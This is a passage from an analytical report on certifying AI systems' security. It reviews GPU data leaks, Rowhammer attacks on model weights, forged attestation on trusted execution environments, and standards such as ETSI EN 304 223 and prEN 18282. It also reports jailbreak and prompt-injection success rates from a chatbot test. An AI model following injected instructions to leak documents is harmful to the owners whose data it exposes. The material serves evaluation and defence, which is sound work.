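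The team also examined six routes by which data travels between the processor and the accelerator. It could say little about the route that carries customers' data and weights, because the software that handles it is closed.

Cost is another obstacle. According to Gu and colleagues, opening a modern GPU package to probe its memory is likely to destroy the chip, so a laboratory would need several expensive accelerators for one test.

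Large models also run on many chips at once. The team's server had eight H100s but did not support confidential computing across them, so the team used only one in its experiments. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the H100 leaves its own memory and the direct links between accelerators unencrypted, while its successor, the B100, encrypts both. A buyer can therefore infer little about a model that runs on eight H100s from a good result on one.

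### Leaks between customers

In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf published *LeftoverLocals*, which showed that on some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, a program could read data that another program had left in a small, fast memory on the chip. The researchers used this to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. Apple had already fixed its newest processors, Qualcomm patched some devices, and AMD planned an optional mode that prevents the leak.

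Newer leaks are less direct. NVIDIA lets operators divide a GPU into partitions and give each customer one. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) tested these partitions on the GH200, which combines a processor and an accelerator. They found that the partitions still share a driver and the counters that track memory use. From one partition, they could identify with around 90% accuracy which language model was running in another, and estimate the length of its prompt to within about five tokens on average, though they could not read the prompt.

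Two cooperating programs could also pass about 8,500 bits per second across the boundary. At that rate, a model with seven billion 16-bit weights would take about five months to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take 0.03 seconds. The attacker would first need a program inside the victim's partition.

NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider the leak a security issue, because it is coarse and customers who distrust each other do not share the chip's high-speed link. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not require customers to share the link. An assessor would need a written claim to settle the dispute. The GH200 fails if the claim is that no information passes between partitions, but this experiment does not refute the narrower claim that no customer can read another's data.

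### Bit errors that damage a model

Rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to produce it on a discrete GPU, an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card with error correction switched off. They found only eight bit flips in the four memory banks they tested, but a single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%.

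Such a small change can have this effect because of how computers store weights. In a common 16-bit format, one bit controls a factor of 65,536, so flipping it can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. An attacker can flip bits without physical access if they are allowed to run a program on the same GPU, as cloud customers are when they take turns on a card.

NVIDIA responded by recommending error correction, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. On these cards, error correction can repair one wrong bit in each 16-byte block and detect two, but it may miss three. This was enough while errors were rare, but a year later Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced far more of them in *GPUThor*.

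| Experiment | Card | Bit errors per gigabyte, error correction off |
|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | A6000 | 16 |
| *GPUThor* | A6000 | 114,488 |
| *GPUThor* | A5000 | 377,552 |
| *GPUThor* | A4500 | 75,024 |
| *GPUThor* | A4000 | 72,768 |

With error correction on, the A6000 suffered an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one disabled the GPU until someone reset it. The researchers also used such errors to take full control of the host computer. Preparation took four days, and the attack took under two minutes. In one case the attack worked despite an active IOMMU, a hardware filter that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach.

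An improved attack raised the number of errors on the same model of card, the A6000, from 16 per gigabyte to over 114,000. A laboratory that tested an A6000 with the 2025 method could reasonably have passed it with error correction on, but that verdict would have been wrong a year later.

The attack produced no errors on the newer GPUs in the study or on those with HBM, the type of memory in accelerators such as the H100. The email assistant may therefore be safe from this attack in a modern data centre, though a failed attack is only weak evidence of security.

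NVIDIA issued a notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. NVIDIA advises combining error correction with the IOMMU, monitoring errors and reviewing who shares each GPU, according to a summary by OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers. Updating the driver does not fully fix the problem. The GPUThor attack has no CVE number, so a buyer who searched only the vulnerability register would miss it.

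### Reading a model from physical signals

Chips emit faint electromagnetic signals as they compute. *Kraken* (2026) describes one attack that extracts a neural network's weights from these signals at close range, and another that targets language models from further away. Other components on the chip add noise, and a model with billions of weights would presumably be much harder to extract in full than a small one.

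Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed models by eavesdropping on the connections between chips. Encrypting those connections makes this much harder. But the accelerator has to decrypt the weights to use them, so signals from the chip itself could still reveal information about them. Laboratories already test smart cards for this kind of leak. Accelerators would need a similar test, with a stated distance and measuring time.

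### How confidential computing and attestation work

Suppose the company that owns the email assistant rents a server from a cloud provider it does not trust. It can run the assistant in a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment whose memory the processor encrypts with keys the provider does not have. NVIDIA's version extends this protection to the accelerator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this protection on the Blackwell generation as covering weights and prompts on the processor, in the accelerator's memory and on the links between them.

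Before it sends any secrets, the company needs evidence that the protection is on. On the H100, Gu and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip and signs a certificate for it.
2. At start-up, the chip checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware. It then combines its secret with measurements of the firmware to create a second key, the attestation key.
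3. Software in the company's virtual machine, the verifier, collects the chip's certificates. It checks that they lead back to NVIDIA's root certificate, of which it keeps its own copy, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked.
4. The chip sends a report with 64 measurements, which are fingerprints of items such as firmware and settings. It signs the report with the attestation key.
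5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed list of approved values and compares them with the report.
6. If everything matches, the company can let the accelerator start work.

The processor produces a similar signed report about the virtual machine, and the company has to check both.

AMD's version also has to prevent an operator from installing old, vulnerable firmware and reporting it as new. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain the mathematics. The chip starts from a secret root value *s*₂₅₅ and repeatedly applies a hash function *H*, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse:

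*s*ᵢ₋₁ = *H*(*s*ᵢ)

In simplified form, firmware version 10 receives a signing key based on *s*₁₀. It can use *s*₁₀ to compute the values for versions 9 and below, but not the value for version 11. Old firmware therefore cannot sign a report as a newer version, as long as *s*₂₅₅ stays secret.

### What attestation leaves unproved

A valid report shows that the firmware matches a version NVIDIA approved, but not that this version is free of flaws. NVIDIA also makes the chip, signs the firmware, publishes the approved values and runs the revocation service, so the company depends on NVIDIA at every step.

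Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in a system that passes these checks. The H100 encrypted the content of commands but left some information about them unencrypted, such as their position in the queue. An operator could watch this information and perhaps reorder or repeat commands.

The accelerator's report also does not identify the model. The processor's report describes the software at launch, so it covers weights loaded later only if that software checks their fingerprint first. An assessor would have to read the loading code to confirm that it makes this check.

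Neither report normally proves where the machine is or who can open it. Hardware with a perfect attestation report can also run an assistant that forwards confidential documents to strangers.

### Attacks on trusted execution environments

The company's confidence also depends on the secrecy of the signing keys. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) placed a device between a server's processor and its memory. They built it from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with fully up-to-date status, and could then sign false reports. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a chatbot interface with no protection, by presenting an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own.

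The attack exploits a trade-off in the design of server processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. An eavesdropper can learn from the repetitions. An older Intel design for personal computers avoided this but supported far less protected memory. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot fix the problem in current processors with an update.

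Other attacks need no physical access. Shen and Qin used software alone to extract the root value *s*₂₅₅ from an AMD EPYC Milan processor, and with that value they could forge reports for any firmware version. They started from a flaw that AMD had listed in 2021 without technical details and used the server's management controller to install modified firmware.

In *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), a team at ETH Zurich modified the start-up software that comes with the motherboard. AMD's design treats this software as untrusted, so its security processor should have caught the change, but it did not. As a result, the team could read and alter a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation. The same group found another way to mislead the security processor in *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026).

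Schlüter and colleagues first considered Intel's equivalent check but gave up because it was proprietary and undocumented. The lack of a published attack on Intel's check is therefore poor evidence that it is stronger.

Before a language model reads a prompt, software on the processor splits the text into tokens. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed that a malicious operator of Intel servers could reconstruct users' prompts by observing memory activity during this step, without decrypting anything. Protecting the accelerator does not prevent this, because the leak occurs before the text reaches it. The researchers propose tokenising software whose memory use does not depend on the text, and report that the slowdown is acceptable.

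| Attack | Access needed | Vendor's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Physical access to the server | Intel and AMD consider it out of scope |
| Shen and Qin | Control of the server's software and firmware | AMD acknowledged the first flaw and published a security brief |
| Schlüter and colleagues | Control of the server's software and firmware | AMD acknowledged the flaw and planned a CVE number |
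| Hornetz and colleagues | Control of the server's software | Intel says software inside the protected machine can prevent it |

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that Intel still excludes such physical attacks. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) refers developers to its guidance on preventing the kind of leaks Hornetz and colleagues found, and AMD's *TDXRay* says the claims for AMD's own processors do not cover the same techniques.

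These exclusions are a problem for customers who use confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator, since the operator has physical access to the machine. They also conflict with the wider threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for NVIDIA's accelerator, in which the attacker may have physical access to the host and only sophisticated attacks, such as opening the chip package, are out of scope. But NVIDIA's protection depends on the processor's, so customers can rely only on the processor's narrower protection. Some users now check that a machine is in a trusted data centre, which requires some of the trust that the technology was meant to replace.

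### Three schemes that could be used

FIPS 140-3 is an American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and stores keys. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and a programme run by NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issues the certificate. At the second of the standard's four levels, tampering must leave visible evidence, and the higher levels add stronger physical protection.

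An accelerator's encryption engine could qualify as such a module, but no complete AI accelerator seems to have a certificate. A certificate would show only that the engine encrypts correctly and protects its keys. The H100's command information could still be left unencrypted, because that flaw lies in which data the system encrypts.

A Common Criteria evaluation could cover more than encryption, but no complete AI accelerator seems to have passed one. A practical start might be for a vendor to certify only the part of an accelerator that holds its identity key and signs its reports, as Qualcomm did with a single security unit.

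To cover the memory, the partitions and the links as well, evaluators would need a protection profile for accelerators and a catalogue of scored attacks like the one for smart cards. The profile would also have to specify whether the operator counts as an attacker. If so, needing equipment that costs under $1,000 would hardly raise an attack's score.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data centre hardware designs, takes a narrower approach with its Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme. Approved security companies review a device's firmware, including its source code, and publish a short signed report that gives the firmware's fingerprint and lists any remaining flaws with their severity scores. The programme can cover accelerator firmware, but the report has no pass mark, so a reviewed accelerator has not "passed" as it could under the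 other two schemes.

The fingerprint makes these reviews especially useful for AI servers. If the vendor used matching fingerprints, a customer could compare the fingerprint in the review with the one in the attestation report to confirm that the machine runs the firmware the reviewers read.

A firmware review can miss faults in the chip. In the *FABRICKED* attack, AMD's hardware routed memory requests differently from how its documentation described. A reviewer who trusted that documentation could have read the firmware carefully and found nothing wrong.

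| Scheme | What it tests | Who does the work | Main gap for an AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | Encryption, key storage and physical protection of a module | Accredited laboratory; government programme issues the certificate | Data outside the module, separation between customers |
| Common Criteria | The vendor's security claims, including resistance to attack | Licensed laboratory; certification body issues the certificate | No established protection profile or attack catalogue for accelerators |
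| S.A.F.E. | One version of a device's firmware | Approved security company | The chip itself, physical attacks, a pass mark |

None of the three schemes would normally test a complete server with eight accelerators, let alone hundreds of servers running one model.

### A secure weight module

Designers could also give assessors less to examine. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" (specialised hardware that protects model weights against theft or misuse) ranked eighth.

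Such a module would resemble the devices in which banks keep their encryption keys. The main claim to test would be that the weights never leave it in usable form, and it would have few connections through which they could leave. A laboratory could examine these connections, try to open the casing and measure what comes out, using methods it already uses for smart cards and FIPS 140-3 testing.

The designer could also limit how fast data leaves the module. If the weights take up one terabyte and the module releases at most 100 kilobytes per second, copying them through that output would take about 116 days, though a thief who accepted a compressed copy would need less time. At that rate, the module could still output thousands of words per second. A laboratory could verify the limit without understanding the model.

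Computation is the hard part. If the accelerators are inside the module, the module may have to enclose a whole rack of equipment, with all the firmware and links that are difficult to examine now. If they are outside, the module has to release the weights to them, probably after checking their attestation reports. It would then be exposed to forged reports like those Chuang and colleagues produced.

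## What the proposed assessment frameworks require, test and leave open

Suppose a laboratory has attacked the email assistant's model, audited its code and examined its accelerators. It now has an attack success rate, a list of bugs and a set of hardware measurements. Standards bodies and researchers have proposed several frameworks for assessing AI systems, but most provide no way to determine whether the assistant has passed, which is what its owner wants to know.

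### What a framework has to supply

A requirement is a condition that the system or the people who run it must meet. A test method is the procedure for checking whether they meet it, including which type of attacker the testers imitate and how many attempts they get. An acceptance criterion defines which result counts as a pass. A verdict rule combines the results for all the requirements into one conclusion about the system.

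| Element | Example for the email assistant | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | No confidential document leaves the company without approval | The laboratory does not know what to test |
| Test method | 3,000 hostile emails from testers who know the assistant's instructions | Two laboratories use different attacks and get different rates |
| Acceptance criterion | No leaks in the 3,000 attempts | A leak rate of 0.2% is neither a pass nor a fail |
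| Verdict rule | The assistant fails if it misses any criterion | Good record keeping could offset leaked documents |

In this example, 3,000 failed attacks would rule out a leak rate above about 0.1% for attacks of the kind tried. Whoever writes the criterion has to judge whether that rate is tolerable, which depends on what the documents contain.

Some publications use "verdict" in a narrower sense. ETSI's 2024 report on security testing also covers test oracles. According to a summary by KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus, an oracle determines whether a single test case revealed a vulnerability. An oracle could label each of the 3,000 emails as a leak or not, but someone would still have to decide how many leaks are acceptable.

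Under the Common Criteria, a product that misses one requirement fails. A framework that averaged scores could pass an assistant that leaks documents if it scored high enough on paperwork.

### ETSI's baseline requirements

ETSI adopted the European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. According to Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news service, the standard builds on guidelines from British and American cybersecurity agencies and on a British code of practice.

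The standard's 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. Each principle contains numbered provisions, in which "shall" marks an obligation and "should" marks a recommendation.

| Provision | Force | What an assessor could check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish fingerprints of model components supplied to others | Shall | Whether the fingerprints match the files | Hosted models, whose users receive no files |
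| Tell users before updating a model | Shall | Notices against the update log | How far in advance |
| Give the system only the permissions it needs | Shall | Permission settings | Which permissions it needs |
| Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks | Shall | Results of attacks on it | Which attacks, and how many may succeed |
| Use independent security testers | Should | Contracts with the testers | Whether to use them at all |
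| Test again after a major update | Should | Test dates against the update log | What counts as major |

An assessor could check the fingerprints and notices fairly easily, but the provision on adversarial attacks is much harder to apply. Every current language model would fail a literal reading of it, since contestants in the Gray Swan competition succeeded against all 13 models they attacked, while any developer who thought about attacks during design would pass a loose one. ETSI also lets operators weigh the cost of protective measures and their own "corporate risk tolerance", so in practice each operator sets its own acceptance criterion.

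Under the standard, the supplier of the email assistant's model is a developer, and the company that connects the model to its mailboxes is a system operator. The developer must test the model before release, and the operator must test the system before deployment, with the developer's support. But ETSI only recommends that developers share their findings, so a company trying to assemble a composite report might still lack the results it needs.

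ETSI is firmer about threats that a developer cannot resolve. The developer has to inform the operator, who has to inform the users. The assistant's supplier would therefore have to disclose the risk of prompt injection even though it had no complete remedy. An assessor can check this by reading what the supplier told its customers, without needing an attack success rate.

The provisions cover data, models, prompts, software, access controls and suppliers, but none is specific to accelerators. ETSI addressed hardware separately in its specification TS 104 033. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026) describes it as a security baseline for the platforms that train and run models.

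The missing test methods may come from a companion document, TS 104 216, *Conformance assessment for AI*. The December standard refers readers to it for guidance on evaluating AI systems, but Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that it was still in development. Without it, an assessor has ETSI's requirements but no agreed way of checking them. To settle how to assess the provision on adversarial attacks, the companion would have to specify the attacks and thresholds or explain how to choose them. If assessors only had to check that the developer had done some testing, two of them could still reach different verdicts on the same leak rate.

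ETSI (2026) also announced a method for automated, continuous conformity assessment of systems that change through updates and retraining, but frequent checks still need a criterion. ETSI also plans a report applying the baseline to generative AI. Its announcement lists deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality risks and copyright as the report's main subjects, but does not mention prompt injection.

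### The draft European cybersecurity standard

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing a separate standard to support the EU AI Act. Their May 2026 draft, *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), sets out cybersecurity specifications for AI systems. It is mainly for providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in recruitment and border control.

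A provider first describes where and how the system will run and lists its assets. The provider then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks matter and chooses measures against them. The measures address five problems: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. For each problem, the draft has separate headings for prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. For example, a provider might deal with poisoned documents by checking sources (prevention), looking for unusual text (detection) and keeping an earlier version of the model to restore (resolution).

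The draft has about a page on threats to generative AI, including large language models, and more than ten pages on measures against the five main problems. It defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, and it counts tampering with the documents a system retrieves as data poisoning. These definitions cover the email assistant's main weaknesses, although most of the draft's structure suits classifiers better.

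### Testing and acceptance criteria in the draft

Clause 11, on testing, is about three pages long. It covers the events in a system's life cycle that trigger testing, and has headings for poisoning resistance, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and composite and red-team tests. For adversarial testing, separate headings cover the choice of relevant attacks, the design of the test and the attacker's assumed knowledge. Laboratories that state these assumptions are more likely to produce comparable results. The heading for composite tests is also useful, since a model that passes alone may fail when connected to a mailbox.

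Acceptance criteria have their own subclause in the draft, 11.9, which is more than ETSI's baseline offers. But the subclause shares a page with two kinds of test and the start of the documentation clause. That leaves little room to set thresholds for every type of high-risk system the draft covers, so providers will probably have to set most of their own.

CEN-CENELEC says the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution achieves its goal. These criteria are useful for judging individual measures. For example, a provider could show that its filter catches a stated share of hostile documents. But an assessor would still need a rule for deciding whether the whole system passes when one measure works well and another only partly.

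*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) makes a good case for keeping thresholds out of general standards. It argues that general standards should define families of tests, while profiles for particular fields set the targets and acceptance criteria. One leak in a thousand attempts might be tolerable for an office furniture catalogue but not for medical records. The paper also recommends a standard structure for evidence that links each claim to a test report or process record and to the legal provision it supports. Assessors could then check the links without needing the provider to explain how its files are organised.

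But somebody has to write those profiles. Until they exist, providers can choose convenient thresholds, much as Huawei set its own pass marks for MindSpore.

### Justified alternatives

CEN-CENELEC acknowledges that AI security techniques are more mature for some types of system than for others. If a specific technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation.

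This flexibility makes sense for language models, because a standard that demanded a reliable filter against prompt injection would either exclude every assistant or encourage providers to buy filters that do not work. A provider may offer better protection by requiring an employee to approve all outgoing documents.

But the same rule could excuse a much weaker measure. Another provider might argue that approval would slow its customers down and offer to log outgoing messages instead. Logging helps the company investigate a leak only after the document is gone. To judge such a justification fairly, an assessor would need to compare how often attacks succeed under the alternative and under the original measure. If the provider only has to supply an argument, the result may depend more on how well the argument is written than on how secure the system is.

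### What leaving out infrastructure means

The draft covers only AI-specific cybersecurity, which avoids duplicating established standards for servers and networks. Conventional requirements for the supporting infrastructure still apply, but the provider has to find them in other documents, and CEN-CENELEC intends the draft to be used alongside these.

The division is hard to maintain when an ordinary flaw has effects specific to AI, as with the memory errors that ruined the accuracy of image-recognition models. The chip specialist might see the models' accuracy as someone else's concern, while the AI assessor assumes the memory is sound.

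The legal duty also seems to cover more than the draft does. A non-binding guide from the Spanish AI agency, AESIA (2025), concentrates on AI-specific measures, as the draft does, but advises providers to consider the underlying infrastructure as appropriate. It also lists hardware tampering in the supply chain and attacks that exploit physical signals such as power consumption. An assessor could combine the European draft with one of the hardware schemes described earlier, but would need another rule for combining their results.

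### Article 15(5) and its timetable

The draft supports Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Providers must take measures suited to the circumstances and risks, including, where appropriate, measures against the five problems around which the draft is organised.

The email assistant would not normally count as high-risk, though CEN-CENELEC allows providers of other systems to use the draft too. If the company also used the assistant to rank job applications, the article would apply. An applicant who hid instructions in a CV would clearly be a third party altering the system's output. The article is less clear about authorised users who jailbreak the system, since they are arguably not unauthorised third parties.

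Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act sets no attack success rate. A harmonised standard can give providers more certainty, because a product that conforms to one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The presumption starts only when the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, and prEN 18282 is still a draft. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amending regulation has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems.

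| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | CEN-CENELEC submitted the cybersecurity draft for enquiry |
| 15 July 2026 | The public comment period in Germany ended |
| 14 October 2026 | The quality management standard EN 18286 became applicable |
| 12 January 2027 | Forecast publication of the cybersecurity standard |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
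| August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to the remaining high-risk systems |

The German dates come from *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from DIN, Germany's standards body. A timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

If CEN-CENELEC keeps to its forecast, providers of Annex III systems will have less than 11 months between the standard's publication and the date their duties begin. The standard may also be published with known shortcomings. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that AI standards may skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, in which case the committee deals with comments in the next version. If that happens here, an objection made in June to vague acceptance criteria would not be addressed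 until the second edition.

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, recorded that EN 18286, the quality management standard, became applicable as a harmonised standard in October. Providers can therefore use it to show that they have orderly procedures, but there is not yet a harmonised standard they can use to show that their systems resist attack.

### A Common Criteria profile for AI

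The European draft's binding annex listing AI-specific assets may also be useful to Common Criteria laboratories. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes a modular protection profile for systems that use machine learning. It is the abstract of a talk scheduled for 1 October 2026 at the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome. The presenters say that most current work tries to exploit the model itself, whereas they apply traditional vulnerability analysis and penetration testing to AI-specific assets, such as those in the draft. They argue that this can be a solid basis for certifying an AI system.

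For the email assistant, these assets would probably include the weights, training data, standing instructions and filter settings. Evaluators would then mainly try to steal the weights from the server, replace the filter settings or insert documents into the training data, rather than search for emails that mislead the model.

The proposal's greatest strength is that it comes with a complete method. The Common Criteria already has a verdict rule and an attack potential scale with pass limits. Laboratories know how to test whether an outsider can reach a protected file. They can also inspect a developer's premises and procedures, which helps against poisoning that may not be detectable in the finished weights. With a shared profile, each vendor would no longer have to define its own threats and requirements, as Huawei did for MindSpore.

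The main objection is that an attacker can often do damage without touching the listed assets. A product could protect every AI-specific asset and still follow instructions in an attacker's email and leak the documents its owner bought it to handle.

The profile's writers could add those documents to the assets and count a hostile email as an attack path. But the prompt attack rated earlier scored only 3 points for attack potential, so the assistant would fail at every level. A profile that includes prompt injection may therefore produce no certificates. That might accurately reflect the assistant's security, but vendors would have little reason to apply. If the profile excludes prompt injection, its certificates would not cover the assistant's main risk.

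Generality could also be a weakness. A profile that covers both face recognition and language models can set the same requirements for protecting weights, but it can't use the same attacks to test both. Modules could solve this if each had its own attack catalogue and scored examples. Otherwise, the profile would be much better for assessing resistance to weight theft and software tampering than to attacks through the model's normal input.

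### Five other frameworks

ISO/IEC 27090 is an international guidance document on security threats to AI systems. CEN-CENELEC still cited it as a draft in May 2026 and used its definitions of data poisoning and model theft with small changes. Such guidance can help different assessors use the same terms and consider the same threats, but it does not set requirements that a product can pass or fail.

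NIST proposed its control overlays for AI in an August 2025 concept paper. An overlay selects and adapts controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, for a particular use. The proposal covers generative AI, predictive AI, agents and AI developers. American federal agencies already have procedures for examining the general controls, so an assessor could reuse much of that work for access rights and logging. Those procedures would not set a limit on how many prompt injections may succeed. In the federal system, a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk rather than applying a fixed threshold.

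OWASP, a non-profit known for its list of common web vulnerabilities, was developing an AI Security Verification Standard in 2025, modelled on an earlier one for web applications. The standard phrases requirements as statements that a tester can verify and sorts them into three levels, so a developer could ask for a test at one level and receive a list of unmet requirements. This format works well for a statement such as "the system asks for approval before sending a document", but a requirement to resist hostile prompts would also need to specify a number of attempts and a pass threshold.

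Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published its AIC4 catalogue for AI cloud services in 2021. The catalogue builds on the office's general criteria for cloud security and covers security and robustness, along with topics such as data quality and bias. An independent auditor examines the provider's controls and gives an opinion on them, either for one date or over a period. The provider must have tested its models against attacks, but it makes many of the decisions about which attacks matter and how much remaining risk to accept. AIC4 therefore gives auditors a clear procedure for reaching an opinion, but the services that receive one may differ greatly in how well they resist attacks.

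Since March 2024, China has had a national standard for assessing the security of machine-learning algorithms, GB/T 42888-2023, which is recommended but not compulsory. It contains security requirements, methods for assessing them and an assessment process. Having all three in one document is useful because a provider can see how an assessor will check each requirement. The standard covers only algorithms and the services that use them, so a complete assessment would still need other standards for the accelerators and the data centre.

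### STRIDE-AI and a test on a chatbot

Researchers have tried to connect these elements in smaller frameworks. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts STRIDE, an established way of listing threats to software. It stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In the AI version, tampering includes poisoning training data, and elevation of privilege means getting a model to ignore its restrictions.

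An assessor using the framework goes through six phases: defining the scope, listing assets, modelling threats, looking for vulnerabilities, attacking the system and reporting. A web tool keeps later phases locked until the earlier ones are complete. The assessor then rates the likelihood and impact of each threat from 1 to 5 and multiplies them:

risk = likelihood × impact

A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium and anything lower is low.

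The trial used a chatbot, much like the email assistant, that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz assembled 50 hostile prompts and ran each three times, for 150 interactions. Two reviewers decided which attacks had succeeded. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz then removed markup from the documents the chatbot retrieved, added markers around customers' emails to separate them from instructions, and tested the chatbot again.

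| Type of attack | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 10% |
| Instructions split into fragments | 90% | 20% |
| Manipulated context | 80% | 15% |
| Escalating role play | 85% | 20% |
| Instructions in retrieved documents | 75% | 10% |
| Overall | 80% | 15% |

The drop is large enough to suggest that the changes helped against these attacks. The percentages seem to be rounded, because 15% of 30 interactions would be 4.5. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz do not describe any new attacks designed to get around the added markers, so a determined attacker could probably succeed more than 15% of the time.

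The risk score is harder to interpret. The pair lowered the likelihood of the main threat from 4 to 2 and left its impact at 5, so the risk fell from 20 (critical) to 10 (medium). But the likelihood scale depends on the expertise and tools an attack needs, and a lower success rate does not by itself mean that an attack needs more expertise. If each attempt independently succeeded 15% of the time, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within five attempts, which many owners would not consider a medium risk.

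Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgement and that they tested only one small system in a sandbox. Unlike ETSI's baseline, the framework combines a threat list, tests and a rule for grading the result, but it does not specify which grade is a pass.

### A fixed rule, applied to five projects

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) replaces the assessor's overall impression with a published formula, so that the same evidence always produces the same result.

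An assessor scores each security control from 0 to 3 by looking for specified evidence. The full framework has 62 controls, such as access rights, fixed software versions and a procedure for reporting flaws. A program then uses ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI from the American non-profit MITRE, to connect the controls to possible attacks. For each defence in the catalogue, it calculates:

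strength = the lower of (weakest mandatory control, strongest alternative control)

If the mandatory controls score 3 and 1 and the alternatives score 0 and 2, the defence has a strength of 1. The program then rates how feasible each attack technique is, again from 0 to 3. A technique gets the worst rating, 3, if any of its core defences has a strength of 0. It gets the best rating only if all core defences score 3 and all optional ones score at least 2.

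Huang and colleagues used a solver to confirm that, for every permitted combination of scores, the rule produces an answer and improving a control never makes an attack look easier. These guarantees are useful, but they don't show that any project is secure.

The team applied the framework to fixed copies of five open-source projects. It scored only 15 controls, covering 54 attack techniques, because a public code repository contains little information about an organisation's internal procedures. The risk index below is the sum of feasibility times impact for all 54 techniques. The team gave every technique an impact of 2, so the worst possible total is 324. It then recalculated the index as if eight of the controls had the top score.

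| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques with the worst rating before | Techniques with the worst rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 | 25 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42 | 38 |
| cassava-example | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 |

The index fell for every project, yet each still had at least 19 techniques with the worst rating. Reporting only the index would have shown steady improvement even though the most serious gaps in KServe and vLLM remained. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend treating the index as secondary to the ratings of individual techniques.

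The result also depends on how strictly the rule treats missing controls. When the team made every control mandatory, all five projects scored 324, both before and after the improvements. A stricter rule may therefore fail to distinguish a well-run project from a careless one.

The control scores also depend partly on human judgement. A second assessor rescored two projects from the same evidence and gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases. In 11 of the other 12, the scores differed by one level. Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results, but one level can matter because a 0 on a mandatory control is enough to give an attack technique the worst rating. In seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other did not.

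Nobody attacked the projects in this trial, so the ratings show which protections an assessor could find evidence of, not whether they worked. Both assessors gave vLLM one point out of three for access control. The copy they examined dates from January 2026 and probably contained the flaw, described earlier, that let people use a model without the required key. In a separate experiment, the team added an automatic code scanner to a copy of KServe, which raised its vulnerability-scanning score from 0 to 3 before anyone had fixed a bug.

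STRIDE-AI and this framework complement each other. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz test whether attacks work, then grade the results by judgement. Huang and colleagues give an exact grading rule but run no attacks. An assessor could use measured attack success rates as evidence when applying a fixed grading rule, though someone would still have to choose the thresholds.

### How the frameworks compare

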